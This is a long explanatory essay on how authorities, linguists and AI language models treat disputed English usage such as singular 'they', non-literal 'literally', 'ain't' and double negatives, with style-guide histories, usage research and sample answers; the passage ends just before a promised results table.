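The American Heritage Usage Panel voted on all three uses, and the results are in the American Heritage Dictionary's entry for *they*. In 1996, 80 percent of members rejected a sentence about "a person at that level" and "the hours they put in," but only 48 percent rejected it in 2015. That year, 58 percent rejected the sentence about the anonymous reviewer, and only 27 percent accepted one that used "they" for a nonbinary person named Scout.

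Only 4 percent of members born before 1945 accepted the sentence about Scout, compared with 40 percent of younger members. Since 27 percent accepted it overall, a little over a third of the voters must have been born before 1945. A younger panel would have accepted it at a higher rate, though most of the younger members rejected it too. Some may have objected to its opening words, "Scout was born male," rather than to the pronoun.

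Other authorities accepted singular "they" well before the panel did. In 1996, the year of the 80 percent vote, a new edition of Fowler's, the British usage guide, dismissed the objections to it. On his blog The Web of Language, the linguist Dennis Baron quotes the guide's observation that the construction was "passing unnoticed" by copy editors.

Chicago's editors changed their position on singular "they" twice. In 1993, a footnote to the fourteenth edition recommended its "revival," according to Writer's Digest's *5 Changes That Matter From The Chicago Manual of Style, 18th Edition*. The editors later told a reader that "there was some regret at having written it," and they dropped the recommendation from the fifteenth edition. A review in City Journal quotes the sixteenth edition, from 2010, as calling the usage ungrammatical in formal writing.

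In 2017 Chicago's editors accepted the nonbinary use even in formal writing, but CMOS Shop Talk's *Chicago Style for the Singular They* (2017) still recommended avoiding the generic use in such writing. The editors accepted both uses in the eighteenth edition, as CMOS Shop Talk's *Announcing The Chicago Manual of Style, 18th Edition* (2024) explains. One of its examples is "will the driver of the yellow sedan please move their car."

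AP also made room for singular "they" in 2017. Columbia Journalism Review's *Stylebooks finally embrace the single 'they'* (2017) found it odd that both AP and Chicago were readier to accept the rarer use, for people who use that pronoun, than the common generic one. That was clearly true of Chicago but less so of AP, whose entry preferred rewording in every case, as quoted in its own announcement (Easton, *Making a case for a singular 'they'*). By 2022 AP was telling journalists to use "they" as much as possible for people who use that pronoun (Meir, *Inclusive storytelling chapter added to AP Stylebook*), but it still preferred rewording for the generic use, according to a summary by Missouri State University (2022).

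Merriam-Webster's *A Note on the Nonbinary 'They'* explains that the dictionary adds a sense once it has meaningful, sustained and widespread use. The dictionary's 2019 entry therefore records that the nonbinary sense is established, without advising anyone to use it. The American Psychological Association (APA), whose manual many researchers follow, however, endorsed singular "they" in October 2019, both for people who use the pronoun and for people whose gender is unknown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merriam-Webster declares 'they' its 2019 word of the year* (2019).

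The table lists these rulings. It gives every panel vote as the share of members who accepted the sentence, although the dictionary reports some votes as rejections. A dash means the authority made no separate ruling.

| Date | Authority | "Everyone," "someone," "a person" | Particular person, gender unstated | Nonbinary person | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Chicago, 14th edition | Recommended in a footnote | — | — | Writer's Digest |
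| 1996 | Usage Panel | 20% ("a person") | — | — | American Heritage Dictionary |
| 2003 | Chicago, 15th edition | Recommendation dropped | — | — | The Chicago Manual of Style |
| 2008 | Usage Panel | 56% ("anyone"), 59% ("everyone") | — | — | American Heritage Dictionary |
| 2010 | Chicago, 16th edition | Casual use only | — | — | City Journal |
| 2015 | Usage Panel | 52% ("a person") | 42% | 27% | American Heritage Dictionary |
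| December 2015 | Washington Post | Allowed if rewording fails | — | Allowed | Poynter |
| March 2017 | AP | Limited cases; rewording preferred | Limited cases; rewording preferred | Only if essential, with an explanation | Easton |
| September 2017 | Chicago, 17th edition | Avoid in formal writing | Avoid in formal writing | Accepted | CMOS Shop Talk |
| September 2019 | Merriam-Webster | Already listed | — | Added | Merriam-Webster |
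| October 2019 | APA, 7th edition | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Los Angeles Times |
| 2022 | AP | When necessary; rewording preferred | Allowed to protect an anonymous source | As much as possible | Missouri State University |
| September 2024 | Chicago, 18th edition | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | CMOS Shop Talk |

There is no sign of a reversal since then. A Royal Roads University student guide updated in October 2025 still quoted APA's endorsement. ACES's *AP announces stylebook changes; "healthcare" tops list* (2026), a report from the editors' society, describes AP's latest revisions and mentions none to "they."

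### What centuries of use can prove

The generic use is much older than the rule against it. The American Heritage Dictionary dates it to at least 1300, and Merriam-Webster's editors say it has been in use for more than 600 years. Thackeray wrote "A person can't help their birth." Baron finds that Americans began to object only toward the end of the eighteenth century. In 1794, when a critic complained about singular "they" in a newspaper article, the three women who had used it replied that "we wished to conceal the gender."

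This history refutes the claim that singular "they" is a modern mistake, but it does not prove that the form is correct now. Shakespeare also used "thou," which would be out of place in a business letter today. The better evidence for the generic use is that people still say and write it constantly and most current authorities accept it. The old examples also show that it is not a passing fashion.

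Older examples of singular "they" give much less support to the nonbinary use. City Journal's reviewer, a linguist, reports that the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s first example of that use is a tweet from about 2009. When the American Dialect Society chose "they" as its word of the year for 2015, the voters singled out this newer use, but the announcement also cited Chaucer, Shakespeare and Jane Austen. A model that defends "Robin says they are coming" by citing Chaucer makes a poor argument, because his examples do not refer to a known, named person, though the sentence is not wrong just because the use is new.

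### Objections and replies

Many people object that "they" is plural and cannot refer to a singular word. The Washington Examiner's *They Contain Multitudes* calls it "lazy and ill-advised" to write that a candidate must disclose "their" campaign spending, and suggests using the plural "candidates" instead. Merriam-Webster and Baron reply that "you" was once only plural, and nobody now objects to "you are" for one person.

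The comparison with "you" shows that a plural pronoun can acquire a singular use and keep its plural verb, but not that "they" has completed that change in all three uses. A reader commenting on Language Log's *Non-binary "singular they" endorsed by Merriam-Webster* pointed out that "you" entirely replaced the older pronoun in standard English, while "he" and "she" show little sign of disappearing. But the traditional alternative to "they" also has an agreement problem. By the 1850s, critics were complaining that "he" has the wrong gender when it stands for both men and women.

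Making the sentence about the candidate plural avoids the problem, but this does not always work. The American Heritage Dictionary quotes Anne Morrow Lindbergh, who wrote, "When you love someone you do not love them all the time." Changing "someone" to "people" would drastically change her meaning. The thanks to the anonymous reviewer cannot become plural either, because there was only one reviewer.

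Singular "they" can also be ambiguous. "Robin met the auditors before they left" leaves it unclear whether Robin or the auditors left, while "before she left" would make it clear. This is a real drawback, although "he" is just as unclear in a story about two men, and repeating a name solves both problems. The problem is probably worst for the nonbinary use, because a writer may mention Robin many times among other people, whereas a generic "they" seldom continues past one sentence.

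Some critics object more to how the change came about than to the grammar. City Journal's reviewer accepts that the generic use developed naturally but argues that the nonbinary use did not, and that Chicago's editors should not be promoting it. The review quotes Geoffrey Pullum, who defends split infinitives, calling the nonbinary use "a radical break with all previous English grammar."

There is some evidence for this complaint. Bridging the Unbridgeable's *Washington Post accepts singular they or Newspaper style guides as language authorities* (2015) notes that newspaper style guides usually accept a form once it is widely used. Chicago's editors accepted the nonbinary use in 2017 while acknowledging that it was "still not widespread either in speech or in writing."

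But people were choosing "they" for themselves before any manual allowed it. In January 2016 the linguist Mark Liberman, commenting on Language Log's *ADS Word of the Year is singular "they"* (2016), had the impression that "they" for a known person was going mainstream in a way that invented pronouns such as "xe" never had. Grammarians had also imposed a change when they told people to stop using generic "they," which was already centuries old. Whether a form is standard now depends on how many people use and accept it, not on where it came from.

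### The political dispute

Much of the argument about the nonbinary use falls outside grammar. Supporters regard using a person's chosen pronoun as a matter of respect and accuracy. In the Los Angeles Times article, Jasper Simons, APA's chief publishing officer, says writers should try to use it "whenever feasible." When Merriam-Webster chose "they" as its 2019 word of the year, Nick Adams of the LGBTQ advocacy group GLAAD called the choice a positive step in acknowledging nonbinary people.

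Some opponents think such guidance asks them to endorse a view of sex and gender they reject. In National Catholic Register's *AP Updates Journalist's Guide with New Rules for Transgender Issues*, the critic Favale argues that AP is teaching readers "how to view the topic" as well as which words to use. City Journal's reviewer advises speakers not to be bullied into using "they" for a specific individual.

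People's judgments about grammar do not always match their usage. One Language Log reader found "they" somewhat ungrammatical for a nonbinary acquaintance but used it anyway, out of respect. Someone else could consider this use grammatical and still refuse to adopt it.

### Dating the claim and separating the questions

In July 2016, Grammarphobia (2016) advised against singular "they" in formal English and said it would be surprising if scholarly journals began accepting it any time soon. APA endorsed it three years later. Indiana University Libraries' *Style Guide for Gender-Inclusive Writing* reported that, as of 2021, APA was the only one of three major academic guides to fully endorse the generic use. Chicago's 2024 edition made that claim out of date, but because the guide gave the year, readers can see that the claim needs checking.

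A language model can repeat an outdated Chicago ruling. "Chicago advises against singular 'they' in formal writing" was true in 2012 but is false now. "Chicago's 2024 edition accepts it in formal writing" will stay true even if the editors change their minds again, though a model that can search should still look for a newer edition. The Usage Panel closed in 2018, so it will hold no newer votes. "Only 27 percent of the Usage Panel accepted this in 2015" remains true but is poor evidence of what writers think today.

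The model also needs to notice whether a question is grammatical, editorial or political. Evidence of usage can show that "they are" is the usual form for one person and "they is" is not, and a manual can show what a publisher allows. Neither can settle whether someone who rejects the idea of nonbinary identity ought to use the pronoun anyway, because that disagreement is normative. It is a mistake to argue that people are morally obliged to use the pronoun because Chicago accepts it, or that the pronoun isn't English because one disagrees with the politics.

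The questions overlap because authorities can have moral reasons for editorial rules. APA endorses singular "they" partly because it is "inclusive of all people." A model can report that as APA's reason without endorsing or disputing it.

### Answers for the three uses

An office manager asks whether "Everyone should bring their laptop" is acceptable in a formal memo:

> Yes. People have used "their" with "everyone" since the Middle Ages, and *The Chicago Manual of Style* has accepted it in formal writing since 2024. If you think a reader might object, you could write "All staff should bring their laptops."

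A journalist who follows AP style wants to write "The witness feared for their safety" without revealing whether the witness is a man or a woman:

> That's fine. AP has allowed "they" for this purpose since 2017. Just make sure readers can tell that there was only one witness.

Someone whose colleague Robin uses "they" asks whether to write "they is" or "they are":

> Write "they are," just as you'd write "you are" to one person. If "they" could also mean a group, use Robin's name instead.

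The last answer leaves out the political dispute because the user has already decided which pronoun to use. But the model should not conclude that it can call everyone "they." ACES warns that simply using "they" for transgender people can be insulting, since those who identify as male or female tend to prefer "he" or "she."

If the user asks instead whether "they" for a named person is correct English at all, the disagreement becomes relevant:

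> Most major American authorities now accept it. Merriam-Webster has listed it since 2019, and Chicago has accepted it in formal writing since 2017. It's much newer than "someone lost their keys," though, and some people still find it ungrammatical.

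## Non-literal "literally", where dictionaries and usage guides answer different questions

"Literally" usually means that a statement should be taken at face value, but someone who says "I literally died" after tripping on stage is using it to emphasize an exaggeration. Most of the authorities that once rejected singular "they" have changed their minds, but usage guides still reject this use of "literally," even though nearly every major dictionary lists it. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because dictionary editors and guide authors have mostly answered different questions, but a user may still expect a model to say which side is right.

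### Two centuries in print

The *Oxford English Dictionary*'s earliest example of the non-literal use comes from a 1769 novel by Frances Brooke, in which meeting a party of fine women "is literally to feed among the lilies." But the Wordorigins article *literally* (2024) points out that Brooke was quoting the Song of Solomon, so she may have meant "word for word." A clearer example is a satirist's 1801 remark that a dandy is "literally, made up of" powder, a cravat and bootees. Dickens, Twain and Joyce later used the word this way.

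Usage guides began to object about a century after that. The earliest complaint in Kostadinova's collection of American guides is from Ambrose Bierce, who wrote in 1909 that affirming the truth of an exaggeration was "intolerable."

Many people discovered only in August 2013 that dictionaries recorded the use. Language Log's *Frances Brooke, destroyer of English (not literally)* traces the uproar to a Reddit user who posted a picture of Google's definition and wrote, "We did it guys, we finally killed English." Reporters then noticed the same sense in the OED, whose editors had first recorded it in 1903. YouGov's poll report *literally challenged* said Merriam-Webster had "recently added" it, but according to LawProse, *Webster's Third* already gave the meaning "in effect, virtually" in 1961.

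The Week's *How the wrong definition of 'literally' sneaked into the dictionary* called the non-literal sense "completely incorrect." PR Daily's *Dictionaries add informal definition of 'literally'* said that Merriam-Webster, Macmillan and Google "all say it's all right." Despite disagreeing about the usage, both articles assumed that a dictionary approves of a sense by including it.

### What the dictionaries and guides contain

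The OED's history shows that a dictionary can list a sense without endorsing it. When the editor Henry Bradley recorded non-literal "literally" in 1903, he labeled it "improperly used," according to Splice Today's *literally will literally never go away*. The linguist Arnold Zwicky (2011), in *literally*, found the same label still in the 1989 edition. A forum thread, *Has "literally" changed its dictionary meaning?*, quotes a different OED note, "often considered irregular in standard English," which reports other people's judgment rather than the editor's own.

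Other dictionaries also list the use, with a warning. In May 2026, Merriam-Webster's entry for *literally* labeled it "informal" and gave the example "I literally died of embarrassment." The table compares four dictionaries with four usage guides.

| Work | Kind | Description of the use | Judgment or advice | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford English Dictionary, 1989 | Dictionary | Strengthens a metaphor or exaggeration | "Improperly used" | Zwicky |
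| American Heritage, 2000 | Dictionary | "An intensive before a figurative expression" | Critics have long called it incoherent | Zwicky |
| New Oxford American, 2005 | Dictionary | Informal, for emphasis | "Not acceptable in formal English" | Zwicky |
| Merriam-Webster, 2026 | Dictionary | Informal, "in effect" or "virtually" | It irks many people | Merriam-Webster |
| Bierce, 1909 | Usage guide | "Literally" for "figuratively" | "Intolerable" | Kostadinova |
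| Gilman, 1989 | Usage guide | A natural development of the word | "Neither a misuse nor a mistake," but take care | Kostadinova |
| Peters, 2004 | Usage guide | An intensifier, rarer than people assume | Expressive, but take care | Kostadinova |
| Garner | Usage guide | "Widespread but …" | A distortion; delete the word | LawProse, Columbia Journalism Review |

Gilman and Peters are unusual among guide authors. Kostadinova found 32 entries on "literally" in her collection. *Attitudes to usage vs. actual language use* (2018) classes 24 of them as rejecting every non-literal use and 8 as restricted, leaving none that accept it outright. A more lenient reader might count Gilman's entry as accepting it, but three-quarters of the entries would still be against it. Kostadinova quotes even Steven Pinker, whose 2014 guide calls the ban on split infinitives a "bogus rule," as finding the non-literal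 "literally" superfluous.

### How much of the conflict disappears

Merriam-Webster's editors record what people mean by a word, while Garner advises writers on whether to use it. He tells them to delete the non-literal "literally," but he also rates it as widespread, so he does not dispute the editors' record. The editors also warn that phrases like "literally raining cats and dogs" "invite more criticism than understanding." A writer who heeds that warning will often do what Garner advises.

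Some of the guides' complaints cannot conflict with a dictionary entry because they are about style or register. In 1980, one author called the word "excess baggage" and thought his example was more forceful without it. A writer can take that advice about style and still agree that the sense is well established. The Wordorigins post *literally* defends the use at length but says it is probably a bad idea in an academic paper.

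Part of the 2013 uproar was about a change the dictionaries had not made. Merriam-Webster's editors explain that "literally" and "figuratively" do not mean quite the same thing, although one headline announced that the first now meant the second. Columbia Journalism Review illustrates the difference with a job applicant's complaint about a micromanaging boss. "It's literally killing me" heightens the emotion, whereas "It's figuratively killing me" weakens it, and "no one talks that way."

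### What remains in dispute

Estimates of how common non-literal "literally" is vary widely. Kostadinova cites a study of British conversations in which 91 percent of the uses of "literally" went with exaggerations. In another study, of the British National Corpus, the share was under 10 percent, but that figure covers only expressions that could not be factually true, so the two studies may have counted different things.

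It is also unclear how often the use misleads anyone. "I literally died" misleads no one, but Kostadinova gives a newspaper example about a woman who "literally wrote the book on the subject." To write the book on something usually means to be the leading expert on it, but here "literally" means that the woman had written an actual book. The more often people use the word for mere emphasis, the less clearly it conveys that meaning. This is the best argument for the guides' position. Its strength depends on how often readers have no other clue to the meaning, and in this example the book's title comes right after.

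The American Heritage Dictionary's note from 2000 reports no Usage Panel vote on "literally," but YouGov polled the American public. Forty-eight percent accepted only the literal use, 20 percent accepted both uses, and 13 percent accepted only the use for emphasis. Some of that last group probably misunderstood the question, since their answer would rule out "translate this literally."

Garner and Gilman also disagree about whether the non-literal use is a mistake. That is a normative question, and these numbers cannot settle it. Philosophers have developed two ways of understanding this kind of disagreement.

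### Merely verbal disputes and negotiations over words

A dispute is verbal when people agree about the relevant facts and differ only over the language that describes them. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* begins with a story from the philosopher William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing behind it. Once the people arguing separate these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

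Under Chalmers's working definition, a dispute over a sentence is verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in that sentence. It is *merely* verbal if nothing important depends on the word, though a great deal may depend on it in a contract or a criminal law.

Suppose Ana says, "Tom literally died of embarrassment," and Ben replies, "No, he didn't." Both know Tom is alive. If Ben thought she was reporting a death, the dispute ends once she explains that she was exaggerating. But Ben may have understood her and still object because he thinks people should use "literally" only for things that are true. Explaining the word's two senses wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

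In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) call an exchange of the second kind a metalinguistic negotiation. The speakers use a word in competing ways, and by doing so each argues, usually without saying so, that their own way is better. One example is a radio debate about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes. Everyone knew how fast he had run and what he had won, but only one side applied "athlete" to animals.

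If the two sides meant different things by "athlete," then "Secretariat is an athlete" and "Secretariat is not an athlete" could both be true. Plunkett and Sundell argue that the speakers still disagreed. One accepted that we should use "athlete" in a way that covers Secretariat, the other accepted that we should not, and nobody can consistently accept both. The question was worth arguing about because calling someone an athlete is a form of praise.

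Plunkett and Sundell distinguish such negotiations from disputes about how people already use a word. If a visitor asks what counts as tall in some country, a local can point to a man and say "He's tall," and may be right or wrong about the standard there. Two cooks who argue over whether their chili is spicy are more likely to be setting a standard than reporting one, and the standard they settle on affects whether they add more spice.

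A dictionary can help Ben in the way the local helps the visitor. It can show him that many people use "literally" as Ana does, but not that they should.

### Applying the analysis to "correct"

People who disagree about usage may be negotiating what "correct" should mean. One critic might call a form correct if competent speakers regularly use it, while another might call it correct only if careful writers approve of it. Both can then be speaking truly when the first says that "I literally died" is correct and the second denies it.

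The critics are unlikely to leave it there, because calling a sentence incorrect has consequences. Teachers take off marks for incorrect sentences, editors change them, and readers may think less of their writers. So their dispute goes beyond the label to which standard should carry those consequences.

People who argue about "literally" would probably reject this account, because they think they are arguing about whether a sentence is correct, not about how to use the word "correct." Plunkett and Sundell reply to a similar objection that ordinary speakers are often mistaken about how language works, and that we shouldn't expect them to have intuitions about so fine a distinction.

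That reply keeps the analysis possible but does not show that any particular argument is a negotiation. Garner and Gilman might both mean "in line with the norms of standard English" and disagree about what those norms are. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues more generally that genuine disputes about values do not need metalinguistic negotiation. A model does not have to choose between these accounts, because on either one, two people can know everything in the dictionary entry and still disagree.

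### "The dictionary allows it"

Suppose a user asks whether "Sales literally exploded last year" is correct, and a model answers, "Yes. The dictionary allows it, so it's correct." This answer treats the entry as permission, which dictionary editors don't give. It also assumes that everything in a dictionary is correct, which would make "irregardless" correct even though its entry marks it as nonstandard. And it omits the parts of the entry that would help this user most, the label "informal" and the warning about readers.

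Answering "No, 'literally' can't mean that" is no better. The dictionary entry is good evidence that it can, and the examples from Dickens and Twain show that the sense is not a recent blunder.

If the sentence is for a company's annual report, the model could answer:

> I'd cut "literally." Dictionaries list this use but usually mark it informal, and most usage guides advise against it. "Sales exploded last year" is just as strong without it.

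Two friends who want a ruling on "I literally died" need a different answer, because they are asking about the norm itself and have no report to finish:

> It's an established informal use, about two centuries old, and nobody will misunderstand it in a text message. Most usage guides still call it a mistake, to keep "literally" for things that are true. A dictionary can show you that people use the word both ways, but it can't settle whether the informal use is a mistake.

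## "Ain't" and double negatives, where authorities mostly agree

Authorities disagree about "literally," but hardly any of them recommend "ain't" or "I don't know nothing" in formal writing. Linguists do defend both as grammatical in many dialects, so a model that quotes a linguist's defense next to a usage guide's warning can make a near-consensus look like an open question.

"Double negative" can mean two things. In "I don't know nothing," two negative words express a single negation, which linguists call negative concord. In "She is not unhappy," the negatives roughly cancel out. Kostadinova notes that critics of "not unhappy" object to its style but accept its grammar. The arguments about correctness are over sentences like "I don't know nothing."

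### What the usage guides advise

"Ain't" has 46 entries in 41 of the 70 American guides that Kostadinova collected. Nineteenth-century authors listed it as an error and gave the correct form. After the 1950s, more authors accepted it in particular settings, such as jokes, song lyrics, dialogue and set phrases like "if it ain't broke, don't fix it." None accepted it outright until the twenty-first century, and few have since.

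Kostadinova estimates that the odds of authors rating "ain't" "restricted" rather than "unacceptable" rise by about 5 percent a year, which multiplies them by roughly 1.6 per decade. She found no significant rise in "acceptable" verdicts, which are too rare to show a clear trend. By contrast, authors came to accept the split infinitive fully. If a model described the trend for "ain't" as growing acceptance, a user might conclude that the word now suits a cover letter, though most of the newer authors accept it only in jokes or dialogue.

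Forty-two of the guides cover double negatives, and no author accepts them without restriction. The odds of a rating of "unacceptable" rather than "restricted" fall by about 2 percent a year, so authors have become more lenient here too, but more slowly. Even sympathetic authors advise against using double negatives. In 1957, Bergen and Cornelia Evans called the double negative a normal way of strengthening a negative, but warned that "no one who values public opinion can afford to" use it.

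Kostadinova suggests that authors relaxed about "ain't" because it had become largely confined to fiction. She found 39,348 examples in a collection of American texts going back to the early nineteenth century, and more than 96 percent were in fiction, which includes plays. That makes her explanation plausible, but the collection has no recorded conversation, so it can't show how often people say the word.

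### The grammar of double negatives

African American English, which millions of Americans speak, has a rule that "nothing" or "nobody" follows a negative where standard English would use "anything" or "anybody." Geoffrey Pullum, in *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes*, compares this with Italian, in which "nobody telephoned" is "Non ha telefonato nessuno," literally "not has telephoned no one." The best Italian newspapers use this construction, as did Pope John Paul II when he spoke Italian.

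Cockney and many other working-class dialects in England and America also have negative concord. African American English, unlike Cockney, also lets speakers move a negative verb to the front of a statement, as in "Ain't nobody gonna find out," which means that nobody will. The subject must be indefinite, like "nobody," so speakers do not say "Ain't Mary gonna find out" as a statement. Someone merely making mistakes in standard English would have no reason to follow that restriction.

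The best-known argument against double negatives is that two negatives make a positive, so "He didn't see nothing" must mean that he saw something. In formal logic, "it is not the case that it is not the case that P" is equivalent to P because each "not" expresses a separate negation. In negative concord, only one negation is expressed, and the other negative words agree with it, much as "these" agrees with "books" in "these books" without adding a second plural meaning. Pullum adds that if the critics were right, three negatives would make a negative again. They should then have no objection to "I ain't never seen nothin' like it," which has three negative words and a negative meaning.

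Readers who do not use the construction generally understand it too. Rotter and Liu (2024), in *A register approach to negative concord versus negative polarity items in English*, recruited 120 Americans and 120 Britons to read short stories. In one, George works in a deserted shop and tells either his manager or his mother, "I didn't see no clients here." Other participants read "any clients" instead. Participants rated whether George had seen clients on a scale from 1 ("certainly not") to 7 ("certainly yes"). Americans averaged about 1.5 for sentences with "no" and 1.3 for those with "any," while Britons averaged about 2.0 and 1.6.

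This experiment shows that readers don't automatically turn two negatives into a positive. It cannot show that nobody ever misreads a double negative, because the stories, with their deserted shop, made the negative meaning the sensible one. In an earlier study that Rotter and Liu describe, people tended to take the negatives as canceling out when the sentence began with one, as in "Nobody didn't help patients on that day."

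### Why the linguists and the guides are both right

A sentence can follow the rules of one dialect and break those of another. Pullum points out that a French speaker who calls London "Londres" is not making a mistake, because that is its name in French. Likewise, "I don't know nothing" is correct in African American English but incorrect in formal standard English, which requires "anything."

The guides give advice on formal standard English, while the linguists describe English grammar in general, including dialects that few people write in. Pullum contrasts African American English with standard English on this point, so he isn't claiming that "I don't know nothing" is standard. He and other linguists reject the idea that the form is illogical or careless. Labov's *The Logic of Nonstandard English* (1969) traces differences between dialects to social convention and to historical changes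 in which forms have prestige.

The history of negation fits that account. According to Rotter and Liu, double negatives were common in English until the Middle English period. Educated people of higher rank then began using forms like "any," and critics came to call double negatives illogical.

A model can tell a user that double negatives are nonstandard but that they are grammatical in many dialects. It would be misleading to say that experts disagree about whether double negatives are correct, because the experts agree that they don't belong in formal standard English.

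### Research on false balance in the news

Psychologists have studied false balance mainly in news reports, which may quote one scientist who accepts a well-established finding and one person who denies it. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether readers can correct for this when they know what share of experts holds each view.

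In one experiment, he showed 393 people how a panel of economists had judged a statement. For example, 93 percent of the panel agreed, and 2 percent disagreed, that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards for cars. Everyone saw the percentages, but some people also read a comment from one economist on each side. When the economists largely agreed, people who read the comments thought there was less agreement than those who saw only the percentages did, and were less inclined to think that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. When the economists were divided, the comments made little difference.

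Koehler found a similar effect with film reviews. People who read the best and worst review of each film, along with a count of all the reviews, were worse at distinguishing films that critics agreed were good from films they disagreed about. The effect was modest, about a third of a standard deviation in two experiments, but it rose to 0.59 when he made people rate each excerpt, which forced them to pay attention.

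But stating the consensus helps. Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change* (2022) describes three experiments by Megan Imundo and David Rapp. Two-sided coverage lowered people's estimates of how much scientists agree, but people gave less weight to the deniers when the coverage emphasized the consensus. Koehler's results suggest that stating the consensus reduces the distortion without always removing it.

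### How far the comparison with usage goes

Someone who asks a model about "ain't" is in much the same position as these readers. They probably won't check 41 usage guides, so they rely on the model to learn how opinions divide. If it quotes one author for the word and one against, they may think they can use "ain't" in a job application without much risk. Neither study tested advice about language, so the size of the effect on such users is unknown. It is still safer for a model to begin with what most authorities advise and quote a dissenter only if the user needs that view.

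The comparison with climate science fails because the climate would be warming even if every climate scientist denied it. Agreement among editors and guide authors is evidence of a convention, which would change if enough writers and readers changed their habits. It can show that "ain't" is out of place in a formal report, but not that the word is otherwise worse than "isn't".

The linguists are also unlike climate change deniers. Deniers give a wrong answer to the question climate scientists study, whereas Pullum answers a different question from the one the guides address, and he has good evidence for his answer. A model that learned to leave out fringe views might leave out the linguists too, and then it couldn't answer a user who asks whether people who say "I don't know nothing" are being illogical.

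### The objection from prestige

Another difference is that most authorities on formal English write in the standard dialect themselves, so their consensus partly reflects their own habits. Some critics object that by passing on this consensus, a model helps one group keep its dialect as the standard for judging everyone else's.

April Baker-Bell, a professor of language and literacy at Michigan State University, calls the idea of a single standard English "a myth that normalizes white ways of speaking English" and says people use it to justify racial discrimination (quoted in Bankhead, 2021, *Baker-Bell warns of linguistic racism*). Many writing teachers share her concern. The Conference on College Composition and Communication (CCCC), an American organization in that field, set out its position in *This Ain't Another Statement! This is a DEMAND for Black Linguistic Justice!* (2020). The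 title itself uses "ain't," so a model shouldn't tell users that all English teachers oppose the word.

The usage guides themselves provide evidence for the objection, because their writers judged the speaker as much as the word. Kostadinova found that they often called "ain't" "illiterate," "uneducated" or "vulgar," and tolerated it mainly from people whom readers already knew to be educated. One wrote in 1993 that jocular uses were acceptable, but that using the word without seeming to choose it "may brand you as a speaker of Vulgar English." That advice allows a professor to say "ain't" for effect, but not someone who grew up saying it.

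*Splendidly prejudiced*, a study of terms of disapproval in nineteenth- and twentieth-century usage guides, found that social judgments such as "ignorant" became less common over time, while terms of correctness such as "wrong" and "error" remained the most common. The newer wording is politer, but a reader who sees only "wrong" may miss the social judgment behind it and think that the form itself is defective.

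Pullum describes a similar double standard in pronunciation. Speakers in southern England long ago stopped pronouncing a hard "g" at the end of "sing," and nobody called Queen Elizabeth II careless for leaving it out. African American English has an equally regular rule for dropping the "t" in "left," but people hear that as sloppy.

The main reply to the objection is that people need to know how readers will react. Suppose a job applicant writes "I ain't never missed a deadline" in a cover letter and asks a model to check it. If the model approves the sentence because it is grammatical in the applicant's dialect, the employer may still reject the application. Kostadinova quotes a 2003 guide's warning that people who always use "ain't" are "sure to be branded as uneducated."

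Reactions may be milder than the guides suggest, though. Rotter and Liu also asked how appropriate each sentence was, on a scale where 4 meant "unclear" and 7 "certainly yes." When George was speaking to his manager, Americans gave sentences with "no" an average of 4.9, compared with 6.1 for those with "any." The ratings for "no" were only slightly higher when he was speaking to his mother. But the raters were volunteers judging a shop worker's speech, and an employer choosing among fifty written applications may be much less forgiving.

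The reply justifies telling the applicant about the convention, but not calling the sentence illogical or the applicant careless. LibreTexts' *African American Language is not Good English*, which rejects the belief in its title, recommends that discussions of such forms in class or at work focus on dialect differences and expected conventions. A model can do this by writing "formal English uses 'any' here" rather than "that's bad grammar."

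The reply also does not justify corrections that nobody asked for. If someone writes "I ain't got no hot water" and wants help with a boiler, no employer is going to read the sentence and the model should just help with the boiler. Correcting it would do the harm that Baker-Bell describes without helping the user at all. Even answers that do help may have some cost, because millions of them together could keep readers expecting the standard form. That is a reason to word them carefully, but the applicant still needs to know before sending the letter. (Whether models themselves judge people by their dialect is a separate worry, which researchers have tested in experiments.)

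### Answers for a student and a novelist

A student asks whether "The survey didn't find no problems" is all right in a school report:

> I'd change it to "The survey didn't find any problems." Usage guides agree that formal English uses "any" after "didn't." Your version is normal in many dialects, but a teacher will probably mark it as a mistake in a report.

The student learns from the last sentence why the form may sound right at home and still lose marks at school. The sentence does not imply that the guides disagree.

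A novelist has an African American character say "Ain't nobody gonna find out" and asks whether to change it to "Nobody is going to find out":

> I'd keep it if your character speaks African American English, where it's a regular way to say that nobody will find out. The same word order would sound wrong in a statement with a name, though, such as "Ain't Mary gonna find out."

The guides give the novelist no reason to change the line, since many accept "ain't" in dialogue and one from 2005 calls the double negative effective there. But the novelist can still get the dialect wrong. Pullum describes a 1996 newspaper column in which William Raspberry, an African American columnist, made up a conversation with a cab driver who says "I don't be offerin' you my grub," meaning that he isn't offering it now. In African American English, "be" in such a sentence describes what someone usually does,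 so the driver should have said "I ain't offerin' you my grub."

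## What AI models treat as correct English

For sentences that almost every fluent speaker would accept or reject, chatbots know grammar roughly as well as an expert does, as many people who use them for help with writing assume. Much less is known about how models treat disputed forms such as singular "they" and "ain't." A model that edits a text may replace such a form without telling the writer that there was a choice.

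### Grammar that few speakers dispute

In *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024) tested ChatGPT on 2,355 English sentences illustrating 148 points of grammar. They preregistered the study (filed their plan before collecting the data), and *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications* published it in May 2025. The sentences came from an earlier survey in which 936 people judged examples from a linguistics journal. For each point of grammar, linguists accept one set of sentences and consider a matching set ungrammatical or doubtful. For example, they accept "It seems to him that Kim solved the problem" and reject "He seems to that Kim solved the problem."

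ChatGPT did the same three tasks as the people in the survey. It scored each sentence against a reference sentence worth 100 points, rated each one from 1 to 7, and picked the better sentence from each pair. The researchers started a new session for every item, so earlier answers could not influence later ones, and ran each item 50 times.

In the table, agreement with linguists is the share of the 148 points on which sentences that linguists accept did significantly better than sentences they reject. Each range covers the results of several statistical tests.

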